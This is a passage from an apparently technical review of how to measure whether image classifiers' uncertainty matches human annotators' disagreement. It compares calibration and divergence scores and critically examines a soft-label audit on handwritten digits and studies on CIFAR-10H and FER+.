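The method needs only one pass per item once the threshold is known. It is also less sensitive to temperature, because the auditor recalculates the threshold from the rescaled probabilities. With two classes, changing the temperature does not change the sets. But set size is a coarse measure. In this example, splits of 60/40 and 80/20 both give two labels, and with three classes there are only three sizes to compare with people's answers.

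The 90% guarantee also depends on what counts as the correct label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on skin conditions in which researchers calibrated the sets on majority labels. When a label was drawn from the experts' answers instead, the sets contained it up to 10 percentage points less often than intended.

### Calibration error when people disagree

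The most common score for a model's probabilities is expected calibration error (ECE). The auditor sorts the items into M bins according to the model's confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of items in bin m and N is the total number of items. If a quarter of the items are in a bin with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and confidence equals accuracy in every other bin, the ECE is 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.025.

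ECE has known weaknesses even when every item has one correct label. The result depends on the choice of bins, and a model can get a perfect score without using the image, like the earlier model that gave 0.7 to the 4 every time.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* measures a more basic problem with ECE, which treats people's disagreement as underconfidence in the model. On the ChaosNLI items used for the human ceiling, the paper tested an ideal predictor that output the exact shares of the 100 human votes for each item. This predictor always chose the majority label, so its ECE was 1 minus its average confidence, or 0.25. The most popular label therefore got about 75% of the votes on average. RoBERTa chose the majority label for 74% of the items and had an ECE of only 0.14, so it scored as better calibrated than a predictor that reproduced people's answers exactly.

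The researchers then applied temperature scaling, choosing one temperature for all of a model's predictions after training. A temperature of 2.0 cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03. This is a best case, because they chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test items. But RoBERTa's average distance from the human votes fell only slightly, from 0.26 to 0.22, as noted earlier. Fewer predictions were far from the votes, but fewer matched them almost exactly. This is to be expected, because the method softens every prediction by the same rule, without any information about which items people disagree on.

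Tao and colleagues keep the formula for ECE but change what counts as correct. They draw one label per item at random from the human votes, compute ECE against those labels, and average the result over 100 repetitions. The score measures whether a model's confidence matches how often a randomly chosen person would agree with it. The ideal predictor would do well on this version.

The two versions of ECE can move in opposite directions. Tao and colleagues generated points in three clusters. In the ambiguous cluster, each point had a 70% chance of one label and a 30% chance of another. They trained a small network on the majority labels and used the same kind of labels to choose a temperature. The resulting temperature of 0.62 made the network more confident. Its ECE against the majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but its ECE against randomly drawn labels rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. Most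 of the remaining error was in the ambiguous cluster.

Temperature scaling on majority labels was less harmful with real data, but it left much of the error. For a larger version of RoBERTa on ChaosNLI, it reduced the ECE against randomly drawn labels from 27.79% to 10.55%. Fitting the temperature to the full human distributions reduced it to 3.22%. Fitting it to one random vote per item worked about as well, at 2.82%, because the loss on a randomly drawn label on average equals the loss on the full distribution. A calibration set therefore doesn't need many annotators per item, although a test set does.

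Tao and colleagues also tried softening every majority label by the same amount, which they estimated from the model's average uncertainty without using any information about disagreement. This reduced the error to 4.16%, so most of the improvement is available without knowing which items people disagree about. ECE against randomly drawn labels can be low even when predictions for individual items are poor, because it averages over all the items in a bin. It also ignores every class except the most probable one.

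Kohli bins items separately for each class and compares the model's probability with the average share of people who chose that class. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) proposes a calibration error for two-class tasks in which each item's label is a probability. Both methods can use soft labels, but neither checks the match on each item separately.

### Comparing two distributions for the same item

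The alternative is to score each item separately and average the scores. Let r be the reference distribution for an item and f the model's distribution. Total variation distance is the measure behind the 0.26 and 0.22 above:

TV(f, r) = ½ Σₖ |fₖ − rₖ|

It equals the probability that would have to move between classes to make the two distributions identical. Some papers leave out the ½ and call the result Manhattan distance, including *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026), so their values are twice as large. The Brier score squares the differences instead:

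Brier(f, r) = Σₖ (fₖ − rₖ)²

It ranges from 0 to 2. Because the differences are squared, one large difference counts for more than several small ones with the same total.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios of probabilities:

KL(r ‖ f) = Σₖ rₖ log₂(rₖ / fₖ)

The KL divergence is 0 for a perfect match and has no upper limit. It is infinite if anyone chose a class that the model gives a probability of 0, which can easily happen when an auditor estimates the model's probabilities from a few repeated samples. Some studies instead report cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of r. The two scores rank models identically on the same items, but even a model that matches people's answers perfectly has a cross-entropy above 0 wherever people disagree.

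Pavlovic and colleagues use KL(r ‖ f) as their main score for the digits, with people's answers first. The reverse, KL(f ‖ r), would be infinite whenever all six annotators agreed and the model gave any probability to another digit.

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing both distributions with their average, m = ½(f + r):

JS(f, r) = ½ KL(f ‖ m) + ½ KL(r ‖ m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it lies between 0 and 1 bit. Riedler and colleagues report the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is usually the square root of the divergence.

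All of these scores treat classes as unordered, so giving a probability of 0.3 to the 7 when everyone sees a 1 is penalized as much as giving 0.3 to the 8, although the first mistake is more understandable. For ratings on an ordered scale, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the report of a shared competition on learning from disagreement, uses Wasserstein distance. This multiplies the probability that has to move to make the distributions match by the number of steps it moves, so confusing a rating of 1 with a 2 is penalized less than confusing it with a 5. The method would make sense for digits only if researchers first decided how similar each pair looks, because a 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 5.

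### Comparing entropies and rankings

Entropy difference, H(f) − H(r), shows whether a model is more or less uncertain than people about an item, and is negative when the model is too certain. Temperature scaling changed RoBERTa's typical entropy difference on ChaosNLI from −0.26 to 0.12, so the adjustment that gave the lowest ECE made the model more uncertain than people. The average absolute difference fell from 0.30 to 0.21. Auditors need both figures because items with too much entropy can cancel out items with too little in the signed figure.

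Entropy estimated from few annotators is too low on average, so entropy difference also makes models look too uncertain. With six annotators, a model that correctly outputs 90% and 10% for a 90/10 image would appear too uncertain by an average of 0.13 bits.

Rank agreement is the share of items for which the model ranks the classes in the same order as people do. RoBERTa scored 0.62 on the three ChaosNLI labels both before and after temperature scaling, which cannot change the order. The measure works less well for digits. If six people split their answers between 4 and 9, the other eight digits are tied at zero, and the auditor has to decide whether the model's order for them should count.

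Spearman correlation compares the ranking of items instead of classes. The auditor ranks all N items by the model's uncertainty and again by people's, for example using the two entropies. If dᵢ is the difference between item i's two ranks and there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / ( N(N² − 1) )

Suppose four images have human entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 bits, and a model's entropies for them are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.03. Only the last two images are in the wrong order, so the Spearman correlation is 0.8, even though the model's entropy is near zero for all four. The correlation can show that a model's uncertainty rises on the same items as people's, but not whether the amount is right. Including many obvious images can also raise the correlation, even if the model cannot rank the difficult ones correctly.

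### An example in which the scores disagree

Suppose people split 60/40 between 4 and 9 when labelling an image. Model A outputs 40/60 and model B outputs 80/20. The table gives their scores, with the two calibration errors calculated for a large set of images just like this one.

| Score | Model A (40/60) | Model B (80/20) | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.20 | 0.20 | Tie |
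| Brier score | 0.08 | 0.08 | Tie |
| KL divergence, people first (bits) | 0.117 | 0.151 | A |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | 0.029 | 0.035 | A |
| Entropy difference (bits) | 0 | −0.25 | A |
| Same order of classes as people | No | Yes | B |
| ECE against the majority label | 0.60 | 0.20 | B |
| ECE against randomly drawn labels | 0.20 | 0.20 | Tie |

Model A has exactly the right amount of uncertainty but ranks the wrong digit first, while Model B ranks the right digit first but gives it too much probability. A scores better on KL divergence because B gives only 20% to a label that 40% of people chose. This may be the right ranking if the model's job is to pick out contested images for a person to check, but B is better if a program will act on the most probable digit.

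A third model that outputs 50/50 for every image would beat both A and B here, with a total variation distance of 0.10, without having learned anything about the images. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) warn about this weakness in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*. The same model would do badly on images that everyone reads as a 4, with a distance of 0.50, so the problem is most serious when auditors score only ambiguous items or when a dataset contains few clear ones.

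Pastor and Oostdijk therefore add a measure called consensus separation. Their task is to classify tweets as with or without an unstated premise or conclusion. Consensus separation is the model's average probability of "with" for tweets that all five annotators labeled "with", minus its average probability of "with" for tweets that all five labeled "without". A model that always outputs 50/50 scores 0. Of the five systems they compared, a network trained on majority labels had the best consensus separation but was the worst at ranking tweets by how much people disagreed. This suggests that learning the clear cases does not by itself teach a model where people disagree.

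### Scoring against only six votes

The examples so far have treated the reference distribution as exact. In practice, auditors score models against a small sample of votes, and some scores then give the best expected result to a model that is more certain than people are.

Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the distribution they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a score as strictly proper if every other forecast does worse on average. Researchers select and adjust models to improve their scores, so an improper score can lead them to models that match the human judgment distribution less well.

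*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* states, without a proof, that total variation distance is a proper scoring rule. This is false when each item has one vote. If the vote is for class y, the distance is 1 − f_y. When people choose class k with probability πₖ, its expected value is

1 − Σₖ πₖ fₖ

The model minimises this score by putting all its probability on the most popular class, even if only 51% of people would choose it. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) uses the two-class version as an example of an improper score.

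A few more votes reduce the problem but do not remove it. Suppose 90% of people would call an image a 4, 10% would call it a 9, and the testbed has six votes. The table shows four models' average scores over all possible sets of votes. Lower scores are better.

| Model's output | Total variation distance | Brier score | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0.136 | 0.050 | 0.19 |
| 90/10 (correct) | 0.106 | 0.030 | 0.13 |
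| 99/1 | 0.101 | 0.046 | 0.34 |
| 100/0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | Infinite |

Total variation distance is lowest for the model that ignores the minority completely. With two classes, the best output is the median of the possible vote shares. All six people choose the 4 in 53% of samples, so the median is 100%. The median is also 100% for every other image on which more than about 89% of people would agree. On a 60/40 image, the best output is 67/33.

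The overconfident model's advantage of 0.006 is small, but adding more images of this kind doesn't remove it, because the error is in the same direction on each one. It could matter in a close comparison between a model trained on hard labels and one trained on soft labels. Jensen-Shannon divergence has a milder form of the same fault. For the 90/10 image with six votes, the model output that scores best under it is about 94/6.

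The Brier score and KL divergence do not have this problem. If π is the human judgment distribution and r comes from n independent votes, the expected Brier score is

Σₖ (fₖ − πₖ)² + Σₖ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / n

The second term is sampling noise, which worsens every model's score by the same amount (0.03 in the table), so the correct model still has the lowest expected score. KL divergence separates in the same way, and its noise term is 0.13 bits. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, prove that both scores favour the true distribution for any number of observations. Their proof covers KL divergence with the observations first, although their printed formula reverses the order. They also show that Wasserstein distance, which LeWiDi-2025 uses for ordered ratings, generally lacks this property.

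Total variation distance is safe to use with enough votes per item. It satisfies the conditions of another theorem by Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, under which the true distribution has the lowest expected score as the number of observations approaches infinity. With 51 votes, as in CIFAR-10H, the best output for the 90/10 image is 90.2%, and with 100 votes, as in ChaosNLI, it is 90%. The mistaken claim in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* therefore makes little difference to that paper's results, but it would matter more if researchers relied on it to choose a score for a testbed with six annotators per image.

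### Brier score or KL divergence

These two proper scores differ mainly in how they treat small probabilities. Suppose people split 90/10 and the reference distribution is exact. A model that outputs 81/19 and one that outputs 99/1 have the same Brier score, 0.016, but their KL divergences are 0.04 and 0.21 bits, so the overconfident model does much worse on KL. If that model outputs 99.9/0.1 instead, its Brier score rises only to 0.020, while its KL divergence more than doubles to 0.53 bits.

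This makes KL divergence useful for finding models that almost rule out something people see, but it also makes the average sensitive to annotator mistakes. If one of six annotators accidentally clicks 9 on an obvious 4, a model that gives 99.9% to 4 and 0.1% to 9 gets a KL divergence of 1.01 bits for that image, but a Brier score of only 0.05. A few such images can dominate the average KL divergence, especially when most other images contribute almost nothing.

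Pavlovic and colleagues chose KL divergence over ECE because ECE ignores everything except the highest probability. They also report the Brier score to check that their findings do not depend on one measure. The two measures work well together with six annotators per image. If different models score best on the two measures, the auditor can check the images with the highest KL divergence to see whether the votes against the model look like sincere readings or slips.

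### Which score answers which question

No single score covers everything that "as uncertain as people" could mean. The table matches each score to the question it answers best.

| Question | Score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model's confidence match how often it picks the majority label? | ECE against majority labels | Treats people's disagreement as underconfidence in the model |
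| Does it match how often a random person would agree with the model? | ECE against randomly drawn labels | Can hide errors on individual items |
| How much probability is on the wrong classes? | Total variation distance | Favours overconfidence when there are few votes |
| Which model is closest to the human judgment distribution, given only a few votes? | Brier score or KL divergence | The Brier score barely registers small probabilities; KL divergence is sensitive to stray votes |
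| How different are two distributions, on a scale with fixed limits? | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Slightly favours overconfidence when there are few votes |
| Is the model more or less undecided than people? | Entropy difference | Ignores which classes the model favours |
| Does the model put the classes in the same order as people? | Rank agreement | Ignores the size of the probabilities |
| Is the model more uncertain about the items that divide people more? | Spearman correlation | Ignores the overall level of uncertainty |

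None of these scores depends on who cast each vote. If individual answers are available, an auditor can also use Pastor and Oostdijk's measure. For each vote, they calculate how far the model's probability is from it and estimate how unusual the vote is for that annotator, given how the other four voted. They then correlate the two. A high correlation means that the model's largest errors are on votes that are unusual for the annotators who cast them. Pastor and Oostdijk caution that an unusual vote is not necessarily a mistake, since someone who rarely disagrees with the others may have noticed something the others missed.

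## A controlled audit on handwritten digits

Pavlovic and colleagues wanted to know whether people's soft labels improve a network because they record uncertainty or because re-annotation corrects old mistakes. They trained small networks on the same digits with different labels and scored the networks mainly by KL divergence from people's answers. On images that people disagreed about, soft labels brought the networks' answers much closer to people's than corrected hard labels did. The gains in accuracy were smaller, and part of the apparent match between the networks' confidence and people's doubt follows from training on labels that contain that doubt.

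### Separating softness from correction

Peterson and colleagues trained eight networks on the soft labels of CIFAR-10H and compared them with the same networks trained on the original hard labels. Average accuracy was higher with soft labels, rising from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less typical pictures, such as zebras that counted as horses. The researchers attributed the gains to the human uncertainty captured in the soft labels.

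Mode shifts could produce a similar gain. Suppose a digit's original label is 4, but five of six annotators see a 9. Its soft label puts 0.83 on the 9 and 0.17 on the 4. A network trained on this label may improve because the label expresses some doubt, or only because the network is no longer trained to call a 9 a 4. A new hard label of 9 would bring only the second benefit, so Pavlovic and colleagues also trained networks on the new majority labels, as a step between the original labels and the soft ones.

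Earlier work had partly addressed mode shifts as a confounding factor, although Pavlovic and colleagues say it had not. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) compared majority votes with the full set of votes on CIFAR-10H, and found that adding annotators improved classification less with majority votes. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) also compared majority and soft labels in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. The digit audit adds the original labels as a baseline to show how much correction contributes, and scores agreed and disputed images separately.

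### The design

The 5,530 images have about six annotators each. Pavlovic and colleagues trained separate networks on the MNIST images and on the synthetic ones from Ambiguous-MNIST. The networks were one with a single hidden layer, a deeper one of the same type, and LeNet, which is better suited to images. Each network trained for up to 60 epochs, with the same settings for every kind of label, and each run was repeated from six random starting points (seeds). The two weighting schemes for the soft labels produced nearly identical results, so the figures below are for the one that gives "unsure" half weight.

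They classed a test image as agreed if the annotators' answers all led to the same label, and as disputed otherwise. The reported accuracies imply that MNIST had 268 agreed and 189 disputed test images, and Ambiguous-MNIST had 80 agreed and 293 disputed. An agreed image's soft label is the same as its hard label, so if a network learns anything about disagreement from soft labels, the benefit should appear mainly on disputed images, and an average over all images would understate it.

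Re-annotation changed the most probable label for about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the synthetic ones. The original and majority labels are therefore almost the same on MNIST, and the soft labels differ from the originals mainly by spreading probability across several digits. Correcting the original labels could matter much more on the synthetic images.

For the synthetic digits, however, switching from original to majority labels makes two changes at once. It changes which digit is most probable, and it removes the original labels' spread of probability over several digits. A better control would have first reduced each original label to its most probable digit, then compared that with the new majority label to isolate the changes in the most probable digit.

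### Accuracy

The table shows the share of all test images on which each network's top answer matched the new majority label. The last two columns give the gains in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Test images and network | Original labels | Majority labels | Soft labels | Gain from relabelling | Further gain from softness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 74.5% | 75.5% | 76.0% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
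| MNIST, deeper network | 74.0% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 85.0% | 86.0% | 86.7% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Synthetic, one hidden layer | 57.8% | 61.7% | 65.3% | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Synthetic, deeper network | 58.1% | 62.5% | 67.4% | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Synthetic, LeNet | 60.5% | 65.3% | 71.6% | 4.8 | 6.4 |

On MNIST both gains are tiny. LeNet gained 0.7 points from softness, or about three of the 457 test images. On disputed images alone, softness added 1 to 4 points, but Pavlovic and colleagues found the gain statistically significant only for the deeper network and LeNet.

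They also attribute about 3% of the accuracy gains on MNIST to fixing labels. The overall figures suggest somewhat less. Networks trained on the original labels scored 0.5 to 1.3 points higher on the new test labels than on the old ones, and training on the new majority labels added another 0.6 to 1.1 points. The combined gain was 1.4 to 2.4 points, although it would be larger on disputed images alone.

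Relabelling and softening the labels both raised accuracy much more on the synthetic digits, but their effects differed between agreed and disputed images. On the agreed images, LeNet's accuracy rose from 77.7% with synthetic labels to 92.5% with majority labels and 96.5% with soft ones, so most of the gain came from relabelling. Training on the synthetic labels had made it misread digits that every annotator read the same way. On the disputed images, its accuracy rose from 56.3% to 60.7% and then 65.1%, a gain of 4.4 points from each step. The other two networks gained only about 1 point from relabelling on disputed images, and 5 to 6 from soft labels.

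The split between the two causes is not reliable. LeNet's separate scores on agreed and disputed synthetic images imply an overall accuracy of 67.5% after training on majority labels, but the table gives 65.3%. The two sets of figures probably come from different runs. Relabelling added 4.8 points and softness 6.4 according to the overall figures, but the separate figures imply 6.7 for relabelling and 4.3 for softness. Both helped on the synthetic digits, but the results do not show which helped more.

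### Distance from people's answers

Soft labels have a much clearer effect on the networks' probabilities. The table shows LeNet's average scores against people's soft labels on held-out test images. Lower is better for both scores. The KL figures are probably in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

| Test images | Score | Original labels | Majority labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, agreed | KL divergence | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
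| MNIST, disputed | KL divergence | 2.21 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| MNIST, disputed | Brier score | 0.290 | 0.281 | 0.189 |
| Synthetic, agreed | KL divergence | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Synthetic, disputed | KL divergence | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Synthetic, disputed | Brier score | 0.334 | 0.237 | 0.157 |

Compared with majority labels, soft labels reduced LeNet's KL divergence by 60% on disputed MNIST images and by 47% on disputed synthetic images. The other two networks also improved on both datasets, though by less on MNIST, where their divergence fell from about 1.5 to about 1.0. On the agreed images, LeNet did only very slightly worse with soft labels.

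On MNIST, relabelling accounts for 36% of the total improvement on disputed images when measured by KL divergence, but only 9% when measured by the Brier score. The Brier figure is easier to reconcile with a change in just 3% of the labels.

The class for images that look like no digit may explain the discrepancy. The original labels have no such class, so a network trained on them never learns to give it any probability. Suppose one of six annotators says an image is not a digit. Cutting the model's probability for that class from 0.001 to 0.0000001 would add about 1.5 to the KL divergence but almost nothing to the Brier score. A few new majority labels of "not a digit" in the training data could train the network to give the class some probability and prevent the largest penalties. If so, much of the KL improvement from relabelling on MNIST comes from adding a missing class rather than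 correcting misread digits. The gain from softness doesn't depend on this explanation, since it is large on both scores.

Separating the images by whether six people happened to agree also introduces a bias. Suppose 90% of people would call an image a 4. The image enters the disputed group only if at least one of the six annotators dissents, and when that happens, an average of 21% of them dissent instead of 10%. The reference distributions in the disputed group are therefore too spread out on average, which favours less certain models, while those in the agreed group favour more certain ones.

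Combining the groups removes the bias. LeNet's average KL divergence on all MNIST test images, weighted by the number of images in each group, was 1.02 with original labels, 0.79 with majority labels and 0.38 with soft labels. On the synthetic digits it was 1.38, 0.77 and 0.43. The grouping therefore doesn't explain most of the improvement, although it may somewhat exaggerate how much of the improvement is concentrated in disputed images.

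It is harder to tell whether the networks learned which images divide people or just became less certain in general, because the audit had no labels that softened the majority label by the same amount for every image. LeNet did barely worse on the images people agreed on, which is some evidence that it learned which images divide people, since a network that had become less certain on every image should have done clearly worse. But the images people agree on are mostly easy for a network too, so it might stay confident on them without having learned where people disagree.

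Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, included this control in a study of CIFAR-10H. They trained networks on 8,000 photographs and tested them on the other 2,000. The networks' cross-entropy against people's answers fell from 0.73 with majority labels to 0.63 with uniformly softened labels and 0.51 with human soft labels. Uniform softening achieved nearly half of the improvement, but it lowered the correlation between model and human entropy from 0.29 to 0.21, whereas human soft labels raised it to 0.39. Some of the improvement on the digits may also come from softening in general, but uniform softening would probably not have taught the networks which images people disagree about.

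### Confidence and human doubt

Pavlovic and colleagues also tested whether the networks were less confident on images that made people unsure. They measured human doubt as the share of annotators who chose "unsure" for at least one digit. They measured the networks' confidence as in cartography, by averaging the probability assigned to an image's label over the last five epochs and all six seeds. The table gives the Spearman correlations for LeNet. A negative value means the network was less confident on images where more people were unsure.

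| Training labels | MNIST | Synthetic digits |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | −0.70 | −0.68 |
| Majority | −0.47 | −0.44 |
| Synthetic | Not applicable | −0.09 |

The other networks showed the same pattern on MNIST. Their correlations were −0.62 and −0.71 after training on soft labels, and −0.34 and −0.36 after training on majority labels. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that a network trained on soft labels learns to be uncertain when people are.

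That conclusion depends on which images they used, and two of the reported numbers indicate that these were the training images. The first is the average confidence of LeNet trained on majority labels, which on MNIST was 0.99 on agreed images and 0.96 on disputed ones. On the test images, LeNet matched the majority label only 86% of the time. On the other 14%, it must have given that label a probability below 0.5, so its average confidence on the test images could not have exceeded 0.93. The second is the correlation of −0.09 for the synthetic labels, reported with a p-value below 0.001. With only the 373 synthetic test images, the p-value would be about 0.08. A correlation that weak needs more than 1,000 images to reach a p-value of 0.001, and the training set has 1,738.

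A network that has fitted its soft labels closely will reproduce the human doubt they contain. The entropy of the soft labels correlates at 0.76 with the share of annotators who were unsure, so a network that memorised every label would show a correlation of roughly −0.76 between confidence and doubt. LeNet's correlations, −0.70 and −0.68, are slightly weaker. They show that the network learned the doubt in its labels, but not that it can recognise a doubtful digit it has never seen.

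The correlations for majority labels are arguably more interesting, because LeNet was less confident on the images that made people unsure even though hard labels contain no information about doubt. Those images were apparently harder to fit, perhaps because similar shapes had different labels. The many easy digits in the testbed probably strengthen these correlations.

The KL divergence on the test set is better evidence that soft labels teach a network about new images. A correlation between confidence and doubt on the test images would show more directly whether the network had learned to recognise them, and would be easy to compute from the same networks. Researchers have measured the correlation between model and human entropy on held-out photographs, where it is weaker, though photographs and digits differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Soft labels increased this correlation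 from 0.29 to 0.39 in Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's study, and from 0.35 to 0.49 in Singh and colleagues' study of 1,103 CIFAR-10H photographs chosen to cover a wide range of entropies.

### Synthetic labels and human doubt

If the network fits its training labels, the correlation of −0.09 reflects the labels more than the network. That is useful here because Pavlovic and colleagues wanted to know whether synthetic labels could replace human ones. An image's synthetic label gave almost no indication of how many people would be unsure about it.

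LeNet's average confidence on the two groups of images follows the same pattern. After training on synthetic labels, it was nearly the same on agreed images (0.84) and disputed ones (0.82). With majority labels the averages were 0.92 and 0.73, and with soft labels they were 0.89 and 0.61.

The mismatch also appears on the test images. On disputed synthetic digits, LeNet came closer to people's answers after training on hard majority labels (0.91) than on synthetic soft labels (1.61). The synthetic labels spread probability over several digits, but often over the wrong digits or for the wrong images. Part of the gap may again arise because annotators could answer "not a digit", a class the synthetic labels lacked. Training on majority labels also gave a better Brier score (0.237 versus 0.334), which is much less sensitive to the missing class.

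LeNet trained on the synthetic labels matched the synthetic test labels on 88% of images but people's majority labels on only 60%. A developer who had only the synthetic labels would have seen no sign of a problem. The labels are consistent enough for a network to learn and apply to new images, so high accuracy against them is no evidence that they agree with people's labels. Mukhoti and colleagues made these images to separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, and the labels may still serve that purpose.

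The networks trained on synthetic labels were also still changing when training ended, while those trained on human labels had settled. Training the synthetic-label networks longer might change their scores slightly, but it would bring them closer to the synthetic labels, and there is no reason to expect that to bring them closer to people.

### Stability across seeds

Pavlovic and colleagues describe soft labels as a regulariser, something that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. They found that networks trained on majority labels gave more varied confidences for the same image than networks trained on soft labels. To find out why, they measured how much each network's output changed from one epoch to the next. By the end of training, the outputs hardly changed with either kind of label, so the variation came from differences between seeds. When they inspected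 individual images, they found these differences were greatest for digits with two sensible readings, and smaller where the disagreement looked like an annotator's mistake.

Soft labels made the networks' probabilities more stable across seeds, but did not clearly do the same for their accuracy. On disputed MNIST images, the standard deviation of LeNet's KL divergence across seeds fell from 0.061 with majority labels to 0.023 with soft ones. The standard deviation of its accuracy, however, rose from 0.56 to 0.94 points on all MNIST test images and from 1.16 to 1.69 points on the synthetic digits.

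### Few test images and one group of annotators

The error margins in the audit come from the six seeds. They show how much a result would vary if the researchers retrained the networks with the same training and test images. They leave out how much it would vary with different images, which is a serious omission for groups as small as 80 and 189 images.

For example, training LeNet on soft labels instead of majority labels raised its accuracy on disputed synthetic digits by 4.4 points, or about 13 of 293 images. If exactly one of the two versions were right on 44 of the images (15%), the standard error of the gain would be about 2.3 points, and a 95% interval would run from roughly 0 to 9 points. Testing more seeds or more networks on the same images would not remove this uncertainty.

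The reductions in KL divergence appear in two separate sets of digits and are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance in which images were chosen. Still, a few images can dominate an average KL divergence. Repeatedly resampling the test images and recalculating the scores would show how much the result depends on them. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh partly addressed this problem by splitting the photographs into new training and test sets for each of ten seeds. Cross-entropy averaged 0.73 with majority labels (standard deviation 0.04) and 0.51 with soft labels (standard deviation 0.02), so the difference was much larger than the variation between splits.

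Using the same annotators for training and test labels creates a different problem. If they were unusually quick to choose "unsure" or to reject a messy digit, both sets of labels would share that habit. A network trained on the soft labels could learn the habit and score better for it, while a network trained on majority labels would mostly miss it. The improvement therefore combines learning about ambiguity in general with learning how this group answered this questionnaire. Having new people annotate the test images, ideally more than six per image, would separate the two.

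Using the same training settings for every kind of label could also have favoured soft labels. Singh and colleagues found that networks trained on hard labels began to overfit earlier, so 60 epochs may suit soft labels better. When they tuned the settings separately for each kind of label, soft labels still reduced the KL divergence on held-out photographs from 0.60 to 0.41. The shared settings are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference on the digits.

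### The check on CIFAR-10S

In an appendix, Pavlovic and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on CIFAR-10S, which they chose over CIFAR-10H because its annotation method was closer to their own. They trained four networks, including a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. Each network learned from either the full human distributions or only their most probable classes.

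With soft labels, confidence again varied less across seeds. Confidence ended up high for images with low human entropy and low for those with high entropy. This pattern was much less orderly with majority labels. The result suggests that the effect on training is not limited to digits or to one network architecture.

But the check is weaker than the main audit. Pavlovic and colleagues report it as plots, without correlations or scores on held-out images, so it has the same problem as the digit correlations. A network that fits soft labels will be less confident where the labels are more spread out. They also left out the original CIFAR-10 labels, so the check cannot show how much correction contributed.

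The results for accuracy on photographs are mixed. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found 85.7% accuracy with majority labels and 86.9% with soft labels, a gain about as large as the one Peterson and colleagues had reported over the original labels. This suggests that corrected labels were not the main reason for the earlier gain. Singh and colleagues found no significant difference on their selection of photographs, with 78.5% for majority labels and 78.1% for soft labels.

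### The limits that the researchers state

Pavlovic and colleagues chose simple digits and small networks partly to prevent the memorisation they would expect from large networks. They call for tests with billion-parameter models and with data other than images. They acknowledge that the handwriting and annotators in their study are Western. The MNIST digits came from American census employees and high-school students, and the synthetic digits imitate them.

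They limit their conclusion about synthetic labels to the method that produced this set, and leave open whether more advanced methods would come closer to human uncertainty. The classifiers that labelled Ambiguous-MNIST had learned from MNIST's mostly clear images and hard labels, so they had little chance to learn what people find ambiguous. Labels from a model trained on human disagreement might do much better.

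## What audits of image classifiers have found

Audits of standard classifiers on photographs and faces have found a pattern similar to the one Pavlovic and colleagues found in small networks trained on unusually difficult digits. Networks trained on hard labels (one answer per image) tend to be less certain about images people disagree on, but the relationship is weak to moderate. Training on human answers strengthens it, although much of the improvement in matching people's answers comes from making the network less certain in general.

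### Eight networks on photographs and faces

Singh and Pakrashi tested eight pretrained networks from three families. They trained each one further on hard labels, then compared the entropy of its probabilities with the entropy of people's votes on test images. The two test sets were the 10,000 photographs of CIFAR-10H and 3,572 images from FER+, a collection of small greyscale photographs of faces. Between three and ten people had labelled each face with one of eight expressions, such as neutral, fear or contempt. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

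| Source of the entropy | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 34 and 50 | 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.47, 0.45, 0.42 |
| EfficientNet-B0, B1 and B2 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.33 | 0.44, 0.55, 0.42 |
| MobileNetV3 Small and Large | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.49, 0.45 |
| Average entropy of all eight | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Top answers of all eight, counted as votes | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Using each network's highest probability instead of its entropy gave almost the same results. Averaging the eight entropies did slightly better than the best single network on both datasets. Treating each network's top answer as a vote did worse, partly because the entropy of the votes is 0 whenever all the networks agree, which they did on 83.5% of the photographs. With so many ties, even a perfect ranking of the remaining photographs would give a correlation of only about 0.65.

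All eight networks did better on faces. Singh and Pakrashi point out that the FER+ networks learned from the majority label of several people, whereas each CIFAR-10 training image has one label. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and a simpler explanation is that people's answers vary much more on faces. On a scale from 0 to 1, human entropy averaged 0.247 for the faces and 0.075 for the photographs. Most photographs with any disagreement were well below that average. One dissenter among 51 people gives an entropy of 0.042, and two who choose the same wrong label give 0.072, so most of these photographs probably had only one or two dissenters.

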